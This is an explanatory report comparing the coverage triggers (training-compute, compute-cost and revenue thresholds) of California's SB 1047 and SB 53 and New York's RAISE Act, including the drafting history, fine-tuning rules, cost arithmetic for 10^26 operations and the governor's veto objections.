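# How coverage triggers changed from California's SB 1047 to SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

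## The three laws and what a coverage trigger decides

Between 2024 and 2026, California's legislature passed SB 1047 and SB 53, and New York's passed the RAISE Act. All three bills concern the most capable artificial intelligence models. Each contains a coverage trigger, the condition that determines which models or companies the law's duties apply to. The triggers use numerical thresholds for the amount of computation used to train a model, the cost of that computation, or the company's revenue in the previous year. A company that stays below an act's thresholds has no duties under it.

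The trigger therefore determines who bears the duties, and both governors objected to it. Governor Gavin Newsom of California cited concerns about which models SB 1047 covered when he vetoed it, as the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act with a memorandum in which she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

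A coverage trigger set too low imposes paperwork and legal risk on start-ups whose models pose no threat, while one set too high, or based on the wrong quantity, misses dangerous models. In the opening findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature said it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but conceded that models from such companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

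### The three bills

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in February 2024. Both houses passed it in August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in September. It would have applied to any "covered model", meaning one that exceeded set thresholds for training compute and cost. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have required developers, before training began, to have cybersecurity protections, a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and the state's Attorney General could have sued for penalties and damages.

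SB 53, also written by Wiener, is mainly a disclosure law. The advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project backed it, according to the legislature's analysis, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It applies to "frontier developers", who train models above a compute threshold, and puts heavier duties on "large frontier developers", who also have high revenue. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. All frontier developers must publish a short report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents to the state and not punish employees who raise safety concerns.

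New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, has two versions. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the first (*As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul's signature*, 2025), and the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered developers based on how much they spent on training. It required them to publish a safety protocol and report incidents, and it banned the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. The legislature did so through the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a chapter amendment, which New York uses to change a newly signed law on terms the governor and legislature agree to at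 signing. The amendment replaced the whole article with one modelled on SB 53, including California's definitions of who must comply.

The duties grew lighter along the way:

| | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as passed | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety measures required before training | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | No |
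| Special whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of the model's training compute cost, then 30% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

For a model whose training cost exactly $100 million, SB 1047's percentages come to $10 million and $30 million, the same sums that New York's legislature wrote into its first version. Hochul's amendment cut them by nine tenths. (Some summaries give a different picture of New York's first version. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's alert, attributes an audit duty and a whistleblower section to it. The print that the amendment repeals, S. 6953-B, has neither.)

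The triggers changed over the same period and in the same texts as the duties, which makes the votes and the lobbying harder to explain. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the shutdown requirement, the pre-training duties and the audits among the most controversial parts of SB 1047 that SB 53 left out. A company that fought SB 1047 and tolerated SB 53 may have liked the new revenue threshold or may just have welcomed the removal of the audits, so its change of position alone is weak evidence for either explanation.

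All four texts differ from one another in more than their triggers. The closest to a controlled comparison is between SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as passed, which had similar triggers but different duties. Both used thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million, though the RAISE Act also applied the dollar threshold to the developer's total spending. It left out SB 1047's audits and pre-training duties. Both chambers passed it, but the governor would not sign it without a rewrite. The comparison is limited because it is one case in a different state, and the bill still contained the release ban.

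### The terms in the definitions

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on integers or decimal numbers. (The letters stand for "floating-point operation", but the laws count integer operations too.) Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model, and all three bills set the threshold at more than 10^26. The law firm Covington's 2024 summary of SB 1047 mistakenly gave the threshold as 10^26 operations "per second", which measures a machine's speed. SB 1047 did use a speed for the data centres it regulated, defining a computing cluster as one with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, a cluster of exactly that size would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs take longer because they fall short of the theoretical maximum.

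Compute cost, which SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act both used, is what the training compute would cost at market prices for cloud computing. A company that trains on its own chips must therefore value the work at what a cloud provider would have charged. Salaries and data don't count. When cloud computing gets cheaper, 10^26 operations cost less, so a fixed dollar figure corresponds to more compute.

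SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act apply only to foundation models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act had no such limit, so a very large model built for a single scientific purpose could have met their definitions.

Fine-tuning and knowledge distillation complicate any count of compute because both start from an existing model. Fine-tuning trains that model further on additional data. A drafter has to decide whether the extra operations add to the original total, and whether the company doing the fine-tuning becomes a developer itself. Knowledge distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, usually at much lower cost. The smaller model can end up with similar abilities after far fewer operations, and a trigger that counts only those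 operations will not cover it. Of the three bills, only the first version of the RAISE Act had a separate test for distilled models.

Gross revenue is everything a business takes in before it subtracts its costs, though SB 53 does not define the term. A company can lose money every year and still exceed the act's $500 million threshold, and the act does not limit the figure to income from AI. The figure also includes the revenue of affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, that the developer controls, or that share an owner with it. A small laboratory inside a large corporate group therefore counts as a large developer. An outside investor's revenue counts only if the investor controls the developer.

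### Where the figure of 10^26 came from

The number comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to report to the government on their most powerful general-purpose models, including the results of safety tests. The order set the reporting threshold at 10^26 operations until the Commerce Department replaced it. SB 1047's threshold mirrors that one, as Covington observed, and the later bills kept it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, eight months before Newsom signed SB 53, but the threshold remains in state law.

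The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. The model's provider takes on extra duties unless it can rebut that presumption. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would exceed this threshold but neither of the American ones.

### Triggers on the model, the developer and the use

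SB 1047 based coverage on the model. Anyone who trained a model that met the compute and cost thresholds was a regulated developer, whether a large technology company or a ten-person company with one rich backer.

SB 53 and both versions of the RAISE Act base at least part of the trigger on the developer's finances: total spending on training in New York's first version, and group revenue in California's law and New York's second. A company must still have started training a frontier model to have any duties under these laws, however large its revenue. Suppose two companies train identical models with 2 × 10^26 operations, and one had $450 million in revenue last year while the other had $550 million. Under SB 53, both must publish the basic report and disclose critical incidents. The second company's revenue makes it a "large frontier developer", so it must also write a safety framework,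 publish summaries of its risk assessments and send the state regular summaries of the risks from its own internal use of the model. The civil penalty clause also covers only large frontier developers.

A use-based trigger depends on what someone does with the system, regardless of the size of the model or its maker. Covington contrasted SB 1047 with Colorado's SB 205, an anti-discrimination law of May 2024 aimed at harm to consumers, such as when software helps decide who gets a job or a loan. The typical target of such a law is a bank that buys a modest program to screen loan applicants. Buying the program does not by itself give the bank developer duties in New York. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) makes this point about ordinary business customers.

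When California's Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions, it must consider whether a developer can tell before training or deployment that the law will apply, how complicated the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A compute trigger is fairly predictable because a developer has to plan a training run of this size in advance, but it is hard to verify because the developer usually holds the only exact figure. Revenue for the preceding calendar year is already fixed when the test applies, and listed companies publish theirs. A developer of a general-purpose model often cannot know at the outset what its customers will do with it, so a trigger based on use is awkward for duties that begin with training.

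### Timeline

The California dates below come from two bill trackers, FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* and Plural's *Artificial intelligence models*. Most of the New York dates come from Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*.

- February 7, 2024: Wiener introduces SB 1047.
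- August 28–29, 2024: The California Assembly and then the Senate pass its final text.
- September 29, 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047. He then convenes the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, a panel of experts.
- January 7, 2025: Wiener introduces SB 53.
- March 5, 2025: The RAISE Act begins in the New York Assembly.
- June 12, 2025: The New York Senate passes the RAISE Act, as Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, announced.
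- June 17, 2025: The California Working Group publishes its final report.
- September 29, 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, which takes effect on January 1, 2026.
- December 19, 2025: Hochul signs the RAISE Act after agreeing on amendments with the legislature.
- March 27, 2026: Hochul signs the amendments.
- November 10, 2026: New York opens a portal where large frontier developers must register, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).
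- January 1, 2027: Effective date of the amended RAISE Act.

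## SB 1047: covering models by training compute and cost

### Why Wiener counted compute

Wiener chose a compute threshold because nobody knew what a model larger than any yet built would be able to do. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing that April, includes his explanation. He put the largest existing models at about 10^25 operations, a tenth of his 10^26 threshold. Developers and independent auditors had found no hazardous capabilities in them, he wrote, but had seen warning signs that substantially larger models might have some. He concluded that developers should start testing for such capabilities once they passed the threshold, because without tests nobody could rule them out.

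A compute threshold works only if training compute predicts what a model can do. According to Wiener, the "average performance of AI models is predictably related" to the compute used to train them, though he conceded that performance on any single task is less predictable. This matters because the harms in the bill depend on particular tasks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. An average score across general tests is only indirect evidence of whether a model can do either.

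A developer also knows its planned compute before training, when SB 1047's duties began and there was no model yet to test. The bill required data-centre operators to identify any customer who used enough compute to train a covered model. Operators can observe how much compute a customer uses, but they have no comparable view of how well the customer's model performs.

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. They defended the threshold partly on the grounds that it would affect few companies. In a letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), Encode Justice wrote that models of this size would cost at least $100 million to develop and did not yet publicly exist.

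A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected to "equating model size to risk". It told the Senate committee that the definition was too broad, because it imposed costs on large but responsible models, and too narrow, because small malicious models could be more dangerous. Wiener's reasoning partly addresses the complaint about breadth, because required testing is a way to find out which large models are harmless, but it does not address small malicious models, which the bill did not cover.

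### From "or" to "and"

The legislature amended SB 1047 ten times between March and August 2024. The definition of "covered model" changed in these steps:

| Version | Test for a newly trained model | Test for a fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| February 7, as introduced | More than 10^26 operations "in 2024", or similar capability | None |
| April 8 | More than 10^26 operations, or performance similar to a 2024 model of that size | None |
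| June 5 | More than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million | More than 25% of the original model's compute |
| June 20 | Unchanged, with cost measured at the start of training | At least 3 × 10^25 operations |
| August, kept in the final text | Unchanged | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and a cost above $10 million |

The law firm Benesch reported that the first version of the bill focused on models trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", which might have left out a model trained in 2025. The Senate committee explained that the phrase was mistakenly left over from earlier drafting, and Wiener agreed to remove it from the compute test.

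The April version of the bill published by the California Legislature kept "in 2024" in the capability clause, so models would be compared with those from 2024. The clause covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to match a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Performance would be measured on common benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models.

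The bill included the capability clause because developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with fewer operations. Suppose that by 2027 better training methods let a company match that 2024 performance with 2 × 10^25 operations. The company's model would use only a fifth of the compute threshold, but the capability clause would still cover it. The Senate committee described the aim as keeping models "powerful enough to cause critical harms" within the bill as training became more efficient.

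On June 5 Wiener deleted the capability clause and added the cost condition. The April version covered a model that passed either of two tests, while the June version required it to pass both. The April version would have covered a growing range of models, because better methods would have made the capability test easier to meet each year. Under the June version, a model of fixed size can lose its covered status as cheaper computing makes the cost test harder to meet.

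The April text would have covered a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations that performed like a 2024 model trained with five times as many. It would also have covered a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations at a market cost of $90 million. The June text would have covered neither. Both texts would have covered a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations at a cost of $250 million.

The Senate had passed the version with "or" by 32 votes to 1 on May 21, two weeks before the change. Wiener made the June amendments to address concerns from industry groups, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. The Chamber of Commerce coalition had complained in April that there was "little to no certainty" about what the definition meant in practice. The Senate committee's staff partly agreed and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. Wiener promised to make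 the definition clearer.

Deleting the clause made the bill clearer, since developers no longer had to predict a model's benchmark scores before training it. But the coalition had also complained that the thresholds would be obsolete within a year and that the bill missed dangerous smaller models, and the amendment made both problems worse. A drafter who wanted only clarity could have kept the clause and named the benchmarks, or told an agency to name them. The added cost floor suggests that Wiener also wanted to reassure companies with smaller budgets.

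In June, Wiener added a cost condition of $100 million to the definition of a covered model, a figure the bill's supporters were already using. The day after he introduced the bill, Akin Gump's *California Introduces Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a law firm's notice, put the cost of training a system with 10^26 operations at more than $100 million. The sponsors' campaign page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, gave the same figure. If their estimate was right, the new condition excluded almost no models above the compute threshold in 2024, and its effect would come in later years.

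The $100 million threshold served as a guarantee for start-ups. Investors, including the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, were campaigning against the bill partly on start-ups' behalf. Wiener answered such criticism by saying that the bill was not about smaller models, as Amélie Lacourt of the European Audiovisual Observatory reported. The Assembly committee's staff made the same argument in June, writing that the threshold "cannot be altered except by future legislative action". The Chamber of Commerce coalition still told the same committee that it remained concerned about "the impact on startups".

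Another June amendment widened the bill's reach by removing an exemption. Earlier versions had excused a developer from most duties if it could show that its model lacked hazardous capabilities and would not come close to having them. By June the bill called this a limited duty exemption, and a developer could claim it before training if it expected the model to be no more capable than one that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities". The Chamber of Commerce called the exemption a catch-22, since a developer would have to train and test a model to learn whether it qualified. The Assembly committee responded by abolishing it. The staff reasoned that because the bill treated models above a certain size as inherently risky, exempting some of them made little sense.

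The early drafts had a broad trigger but included an exemption for harmless models. The June drafts narrowed the trigger and removed the exemption. That undercuts Wiener's answer to the charge that he equated size with risk, because a developer whose tests showed a large model to be harmless still had to keep a safety protocol, report incidents and, in the final text, pay for a yearly audit.

### What 10^26 operations cost

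Once the bill required both compute and cost, coverage depended on the rental price of chips. The calculation is short:

cost = (operations ÷ useful operations per second per chip ÷ 3,600) × price per chip-hour

If an Nvidia H100, the chip many developers were using for large training runs in 2024, performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, then 10^26 operations take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. A cluster of 30,000 chips would need about 96 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $139 million, so a model just over the compute threshold would be covered. The cost falls to the $100 million threshold at about $1.44 per chip-hour. At $1.40, the run would cost about $97 million, and the same model would not be covered.

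The assumed speed is reasonable for ordinary training. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second for 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training, so the assumed speed is 40% of the chip's maximum. Chips fall short of their maximum mainly because they spend time moving data and waiting for one another. Meta reported reaching between 38% and 43% of the maximum when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on H100s.

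The number format affects the cost more. The H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, and some developers now train partly in that format. SB 1047 counted every integer or floating-point operation equally, whatever its precision. Running everything in 8 bits at the same 40% of peak speed would halve the chip-hours and bring the cost to about $69 million at $2 an hour. A developer could therefore pass the compute threshold and stay well below the cost threshold even if rental prices didn't fall.

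Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, can perform at most about 2.25 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second. At 40% utilization, it performs 9 × 10^14 useful operations per second, so 10^26 operations take about 31 million chip-hours. Rental prices vary widely between providers and contracts, so the $3 and $4 an hour in the table are only examples.

| Chip | Useful operations per second | Price per hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Above $100 million? |
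|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 4 × 10^14 | $2.00 | $139 million | Yes |
| H100 | 4 × 10^14 | $1.40 | $97 million | No |
| H100 | 3 × 10^14 | $1.40 | $130 million | Yes |
| B200 | 9 × 10^14 | $4.00 | $123 million | Yes |
| B200 | 9 × 10^14 | $3.00 | $93 million | No |

On B200s, a training run at the compute threshold reaches the cost threshold when each chip rents for $3.24 an hour. A newer chip can rent for more than twice the price of an H100 and still make the same run cheaper. A model near the compute threshold could therefore fall on either side of the cost threshold at plausible rental prices.

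The bill left some of that choice to the developer. The July definition, as quoted by the law firm Orrick (2024), used "the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training". It did not specify which chips or contracts to average. A customer who signs up for three years pays less per hour than one who rents by the day. If one developer averaged long contracts at $1.40 an hour and another averaged short ones at $4, they would value the same H100 run at $97 million and $278 million. The developer made the assessment itself, which only had to be reasonable.

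The June 5 version of the bill referred to an assessment "at the time of training", which left it unclear what would happen if prices fell during a run of several months. The later wording measured the price at the start of training, so a developer knew before it began whether its model would be covered.

Inflation, like cheaper chips, would have raised the amount of compute needed to reach the cost threshold. From 2026 the $100 million threshold would have risen each year with California's consumer price index. At 3% inflation, it would have reached $103 million after one adjustment and about $116 million after five. At $1 per H100-hour, $100 million buys 1.44 × 10^26 operations, and at 50 cents it buys 2.88 × 10^26. Below $1.44 an hour, any model that passed the $100 million threshold would also have passed the compute threshold, so cost alone would have determined coverage.

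How much this would have mattered depends on which models first become dangerous. If dangerous abilities appear first in the most expensive models, a law based on training cost will cover those models, and the legislature will know more by the time cheaper ones catch up. The leading developers would hardly have escaped coverage, since a run that costs several times $100 million stays covered even after a steep fall in prices. But a company that reproduced a dangerous model two years later at a market cost of $90 million would have had no duty to test it or add safeguards, even if the first developer had found both necessary. The capability clause would have covered that company.

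### Fine-tuning

The April text set no fine-tuning threshold above which a modified model counted as a new one. It treated a modified copy as a "derivative model" and excluded only models that were "entirely independently trained". Most duties for a derivative model stayed with the developer of the original, so a company that published its model for anyone to download could have remained responsible for a version that someone else had trained much further.

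Under the June 5 version of the bill, a fine-tuned model no longer counted as a derivative if another developer had fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the compute used to train the original. The limit was 2.5 × 10^25 operations for an original trained with 10^26, and 2.5 × 10^26 for one trained with 10^27. People who fine-tuned a model had to know the original's training compute to tell whether theirs was still a derivative, so the bill also required the original's developer to give them enough information to do so.

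Two weeks later the Assembly committee's version replaced the percentage with a fixed number. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations created a new covered model and became its developer. A fixed number is easier to apply, because the fine-tuning company only has to count its own operations. It is also a smaller share of the original training compute as models grow, falling from 30% for a model trained with 10^26 operations to 3% for one trained with 10^27. For original models trained with more than 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the new rule shifted responsibility after less fine-tuning than the old one.

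The committee's staff doubted that the original developer could meet its obligations below that line. According to leaked specifications, which the staff warned might be unreliable, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. OpenAI also told customers that fine-tuning began to change its models' behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is one 65-millionth of GPT-4's reported training data. A developer that remained responsible up to nearly a third of the original compute would have to guarantee safety across an enormous range of changes, and the staff wrote, "It is not clear that this is possible."

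Those figures also show the limits of compute as a measure. Training compute roughly predicts how capable a new model will be, but it is of very little use for predicting how far fine-tuning can change what the finished model will do. A few hundred examples may be enough to remove a model's safeguards, and no threshold near 10^25 operations would identify the people who do that. SB 1047 dealt with them indirectly by requiring the original developer to test for the risks of later modification.

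In August Wiener added the $10 million floor, under which anyone who spent less than that on compute for fine-tuning would not be a developer and would have no obligations. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, said in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the purpose was "to further protect the open-source ecosystem", meaning the people who build on models that anyone may download and modify.

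At 2024 prices, the $10 million floor excluded nobody who met the compute test. On the same assumptions as before, 3 × 10^25 operations take about 21 million H100-hours and cost about $42 million at $2 an hour. Rental prices would have had to fall below 48 cents an hour before the floor excluded anyone. It could have mattered later, because a state agency could have changed the compute threshold from 2027 but not the dollar figure. At $2 an hour, $10 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, so nobody who used less than that would have become a developer, however low the agency set the threshold. The floor therefore gave fine-tuners an assurance about later regulation, much like the one start-ups had received in June.

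The August amendments also specified that when several people fine-tune a model in turn, each counts only their own operations. Calvin explained that this was because open models may already have gone through an unknown amount of fine-tuning before release. Three companies that each added 1.5 × 10^25 operations would together exceed the threshold by 50%, but none would count as a developer. Calvin expected ordinary legal principles to stop companies from splitting up the work on purpose.

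The bill's drafting left at least one gap. The final text defined a "covered model derivative" to include a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. Read literally, this leaves out a copy that someone fine-tuned for $50,000, the kind that worried the Assembly committee's staff. The omission was probably a mistake, because the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model. The original developer also had a separate duty to test for the risks of modification, which explicitly included fine-tuning and set no minimum.

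It was less clear what happened if the original was not a covered model. Suppose a company trained such a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then fine-tuned it with another 5 × 10^25. The fine-tuning rule applied only to covered models, so coverage depended on whether the company had to add the two amounts together. The definition did not specify whether the $100 million included a developer's own fine-tuning costs, but the blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, read it as including them.

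The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, made the opposite criticism of the fine-tuning rules. It told the Assembly committee that the bill gave special treatment to the largest companies' models and to anything built on them, and that this would entrench those companies by leading new ones to build on existing models instead of training their own. A start-up could adapt a covered model with $9 million of compute and have no duties under the bill, but it would also have none if it trained its own model for $90 million. The bill therefore gave an incentive to build on existing models only to companies able to spend more than $100 million on a single training run.

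### Requests about coverage and requests about liability

Of the nineteen August changes listed in Calvin's overview, only two altered who was covered: the $10 million floor and the rule that each fine-tuner counts only their own operations. Most of the others changed covered developers' duties or the consequences of failing to meet them. Penalties for most violations would apply only after actual harm or an imminent threat. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" of safety. Wiener also dropped the penalty of perjury for false certifications and the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that was to oversee the law. The Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) described the package as an attempt to make the bill more palatable to the industry.

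The large AI companies mostly argued about matters other than the threshold. In a letter of July 2024, Anthropic asked Wiener to limit enforcement before any harm had occurred and to drop the Frontier Model Division, and the August amendments largely met both requests. OpenAI opposed the bill in August, arguing that the federal government should set the rules for frontier AI. Meta warned that the liability would discourage companies from releasing open models. Lacourt also listed Google's parent, Alphabet, among the companies that the bill had agitated. These companies were training, or planning to train, models well above any threshold that Wiener was likely to accept, so they had little to gain from a slightly higher one and more reason to care about the duties and penalties.

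Smaller companies and open-source developers had more reason to ask about coverage, and both of Wiener's concessions on it addressed them. MultiState attributed the June amendments to concerns from industry groups, and Calvin credited the August ones to conversations with "industry, academic, and open-source stakeholders." Neither named a specific company, so their accounts don't show that a particular laboratory obtained a particular threshold.

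Open-source critics raised two concerns that needed different remedies. One was whether adapting a published model would make someone a developer, which a minimum spending threshold could settle. The other was whether a company that published a model would be responsible for what strangers did with it. A higher coverage threshold would help such a company only if its model fell below it, and Meta's largest models were unlikely to. The changes relevant to publishers limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control and limited liability to harms that the developer had caused or "materially enabled".

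The Chamber of Commerce coalition objected that SB 1047 "regulates AI technology as opposed to its high-risk applications" and argued that liability should rest with the user who meant to do harm. Wiener could not meet that objection by raising the cost floor or softening the penalties, because any trigger based on the model regulates the technology before anyone has used it.

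## The veto and the expert report: objections to thresholds based on size

### Two objections in the veto message

Newsom rejected SB 1047's threshold when he vetoed the bill, taking up part of the Chamber of Commerce's objection. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) asked whether the threshold should depend on the cost and number of computations needed to develop a model, or whether the state should evaluate a system's actual risks "regardless of these factors".

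Newsom's first objection was that the bill missed dangerous models. He wrote that smaller, specialized models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the large ones, so a law that focused on the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. His second objection was that the bill ignored how people use a system. It did not consider whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, took part in critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and it applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" as long as a large system performed them.

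Newsom also complained that the bill lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. But he agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before regulating AI, and he thought a state law might be warranted if Congress did nothing. He didn't criticise any of the bill's specific duties, such as the audits or the shutdown requirement.

The first objection is an argument for a wider trigger, and the second is an argument for a trigger based on use. The combination looked odd even in 2024, when JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) reported that Newsom found the bill both "insufficiently broad" and "overly sweeping".

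No change to the compute figure could have satisfied both. If Wiener had lowered the threshold to 10^25 operations, the bill would have covered more small models, but it would also have covered more systems that do nothing except basic tasks. Raising the threshold would have had the opposite effects. The objections are compatible only if the law drops size and looks at risk directly, as Newsom suggested. Even then, "risk" can refer to what a model is able to do or to the setting in which someone uses it, and these give different results:

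| Hypothetical system | SB 1047's trigger | Trigger on dangerous capability | Trigger on high-risk use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised biology model trained with 10^24 operations, able to help design a pathogen | Not covered | Covered | Covered only in a listed setting |
| Small program that screens loan applicants | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Large general model, harmless in tests, that summarises emails | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
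| Large general model sold as a chatbot, able to help design a pathogen | Covered | Covered | Probably not covered |

Laws like Colorado's deal with critical decisions and sensitive data, whereas SB 1047 dealt with weapons and attacks on infrastructure. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon does so in an ordinary setting, so a trigger based on Newsom's list of high-risk uses would probably miss the harm the bill was written to prevent.

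A legislature could answer both objections by combining a capability trigger for developers with a use trigger for the businesses that deploy their models. But the capability trigger would need some way to decide which models are dangerous. In June, Wiener had deleted the only provision in the bill that attempted this, after the industry called it uncertain, and Newsom did not propose a replacement.

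### The defenders' reply

Supporters of SB 1047 thought a trigger based on how a system is used would come too late. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi argued that the law can either require companies to develop a system safely or let them develop it unsafely and then restrict how people use it. He thought nobody could enforce such restrictions on users, let alone on the systems themselves.

This argument is convincing for the harms in SB 1047, because someone planning a biological attack will not obey a rule about permitted uses. It is much weaker for banks and employers, which regulators can inspect and fine. Investors have nevertheless continued to favour rules on use for AI in general. After SB 53 became law, Andreessen Horowitz stated its position in *What counts as an AI startup* under the heading "Regulate harmful use, not size". The firm invests in AI companies, so it has a financial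 interest in how they are regulated.

Defenders of compute thresholds conceded part of the point about smaller models. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), some models trained with little compute could present significant risks, and other regulations would address only part of the problem. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written before GPT-5 came out, defended the thresholds on the grounds that new dangers were likely to appear first in models trained with unprecedented amounts of compute. It suggested a threshold between GPT-4's compute and the amount expected for GPT-5. Developers would test every model above that threshold for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and if the tests found none, the threshold could rise again.

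A threshold based on size gives early warning, but it misses cheaper models that later become as capable as the ones it covers. The capability clause in the version of SB 1047 that Wiener introduced would have covered some of those cheaper models, which is a reason to think that Newsom's first objection applied more strongly to the final bill.

Evidence from the months after the veto partly supports the defenders. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), by experts whom Newsom convened, quoted OpenAI's statement that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. It also noted that Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them, and that Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early warning threshold for cyber attacks. These warnings came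 from leading developers, as the defenders would expect. But the passage does not give the models' training compute, so it cannot show whether 10^26 was the right number. The report also noted that much of the recent progress came from inference scaling, the use of more computing power while a model is running. None of the three bills counts this computing power.

Critics also objected to the incentives that compute thresholds create. Hyperdimensional's newsletter article *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* compared these thresholds with the Dodd-Frank Act, which regulates American banks more strictly when they hold more capital. Banks generally want to grow anyway, whereas AI companies already want to use less compute because they have to pay for it. A compute threshold gives them another reason to find ways to use less.

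The incentive to stay below the threshold is probably strongest for companies planning runs just above it. A company planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations could cut it slightly and avoid SB 1047, while a company planning 5 × 10^26 would have to cut its run by four fifths. But if companies respond by developing more efficient methods, everyone else can eventually use those methods too, and the threshold becomes a worse guide to capability.

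In a post that Legal Dive quoted, Wiener replied that after the veto, companies building an extremely powerful technology "face no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". The veto left small dangerous models no better regulated than the bill would have, and it left the largest models less regulated. Newsom's argument therefore holds only if a partial law does harm by giving people a false sense of security, and he gave no evidence that it would.

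### Four families of threshold

In September 2024 Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to help California develop an approach to generative AI. They led the Working Group, which published a draft report on March 18, 2025 and the final version on June 17. The report takes no position on any particular bill, and its chapter on thresholds does not recommend a specific figure.

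Bommasani and colleagues call all thresholds imperfect because most risks increase gradually and the law has to draw a line somewhere. They sort the possible quantities into four families:

| Family | Example for AI | Example from another field | When a developer can know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | Businesses with at most 10 employees need not keep certain injury logs | Before training |
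| Cost | Compute-related cost of development | Plants that emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on their type, need a permit | Before training, as an estimate |
| Model | Results on tests for finding software vulnerabilities | Children's products may contain no more than 100 parts per million of lead | After training |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | Online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU face greater scrutiny | After release |

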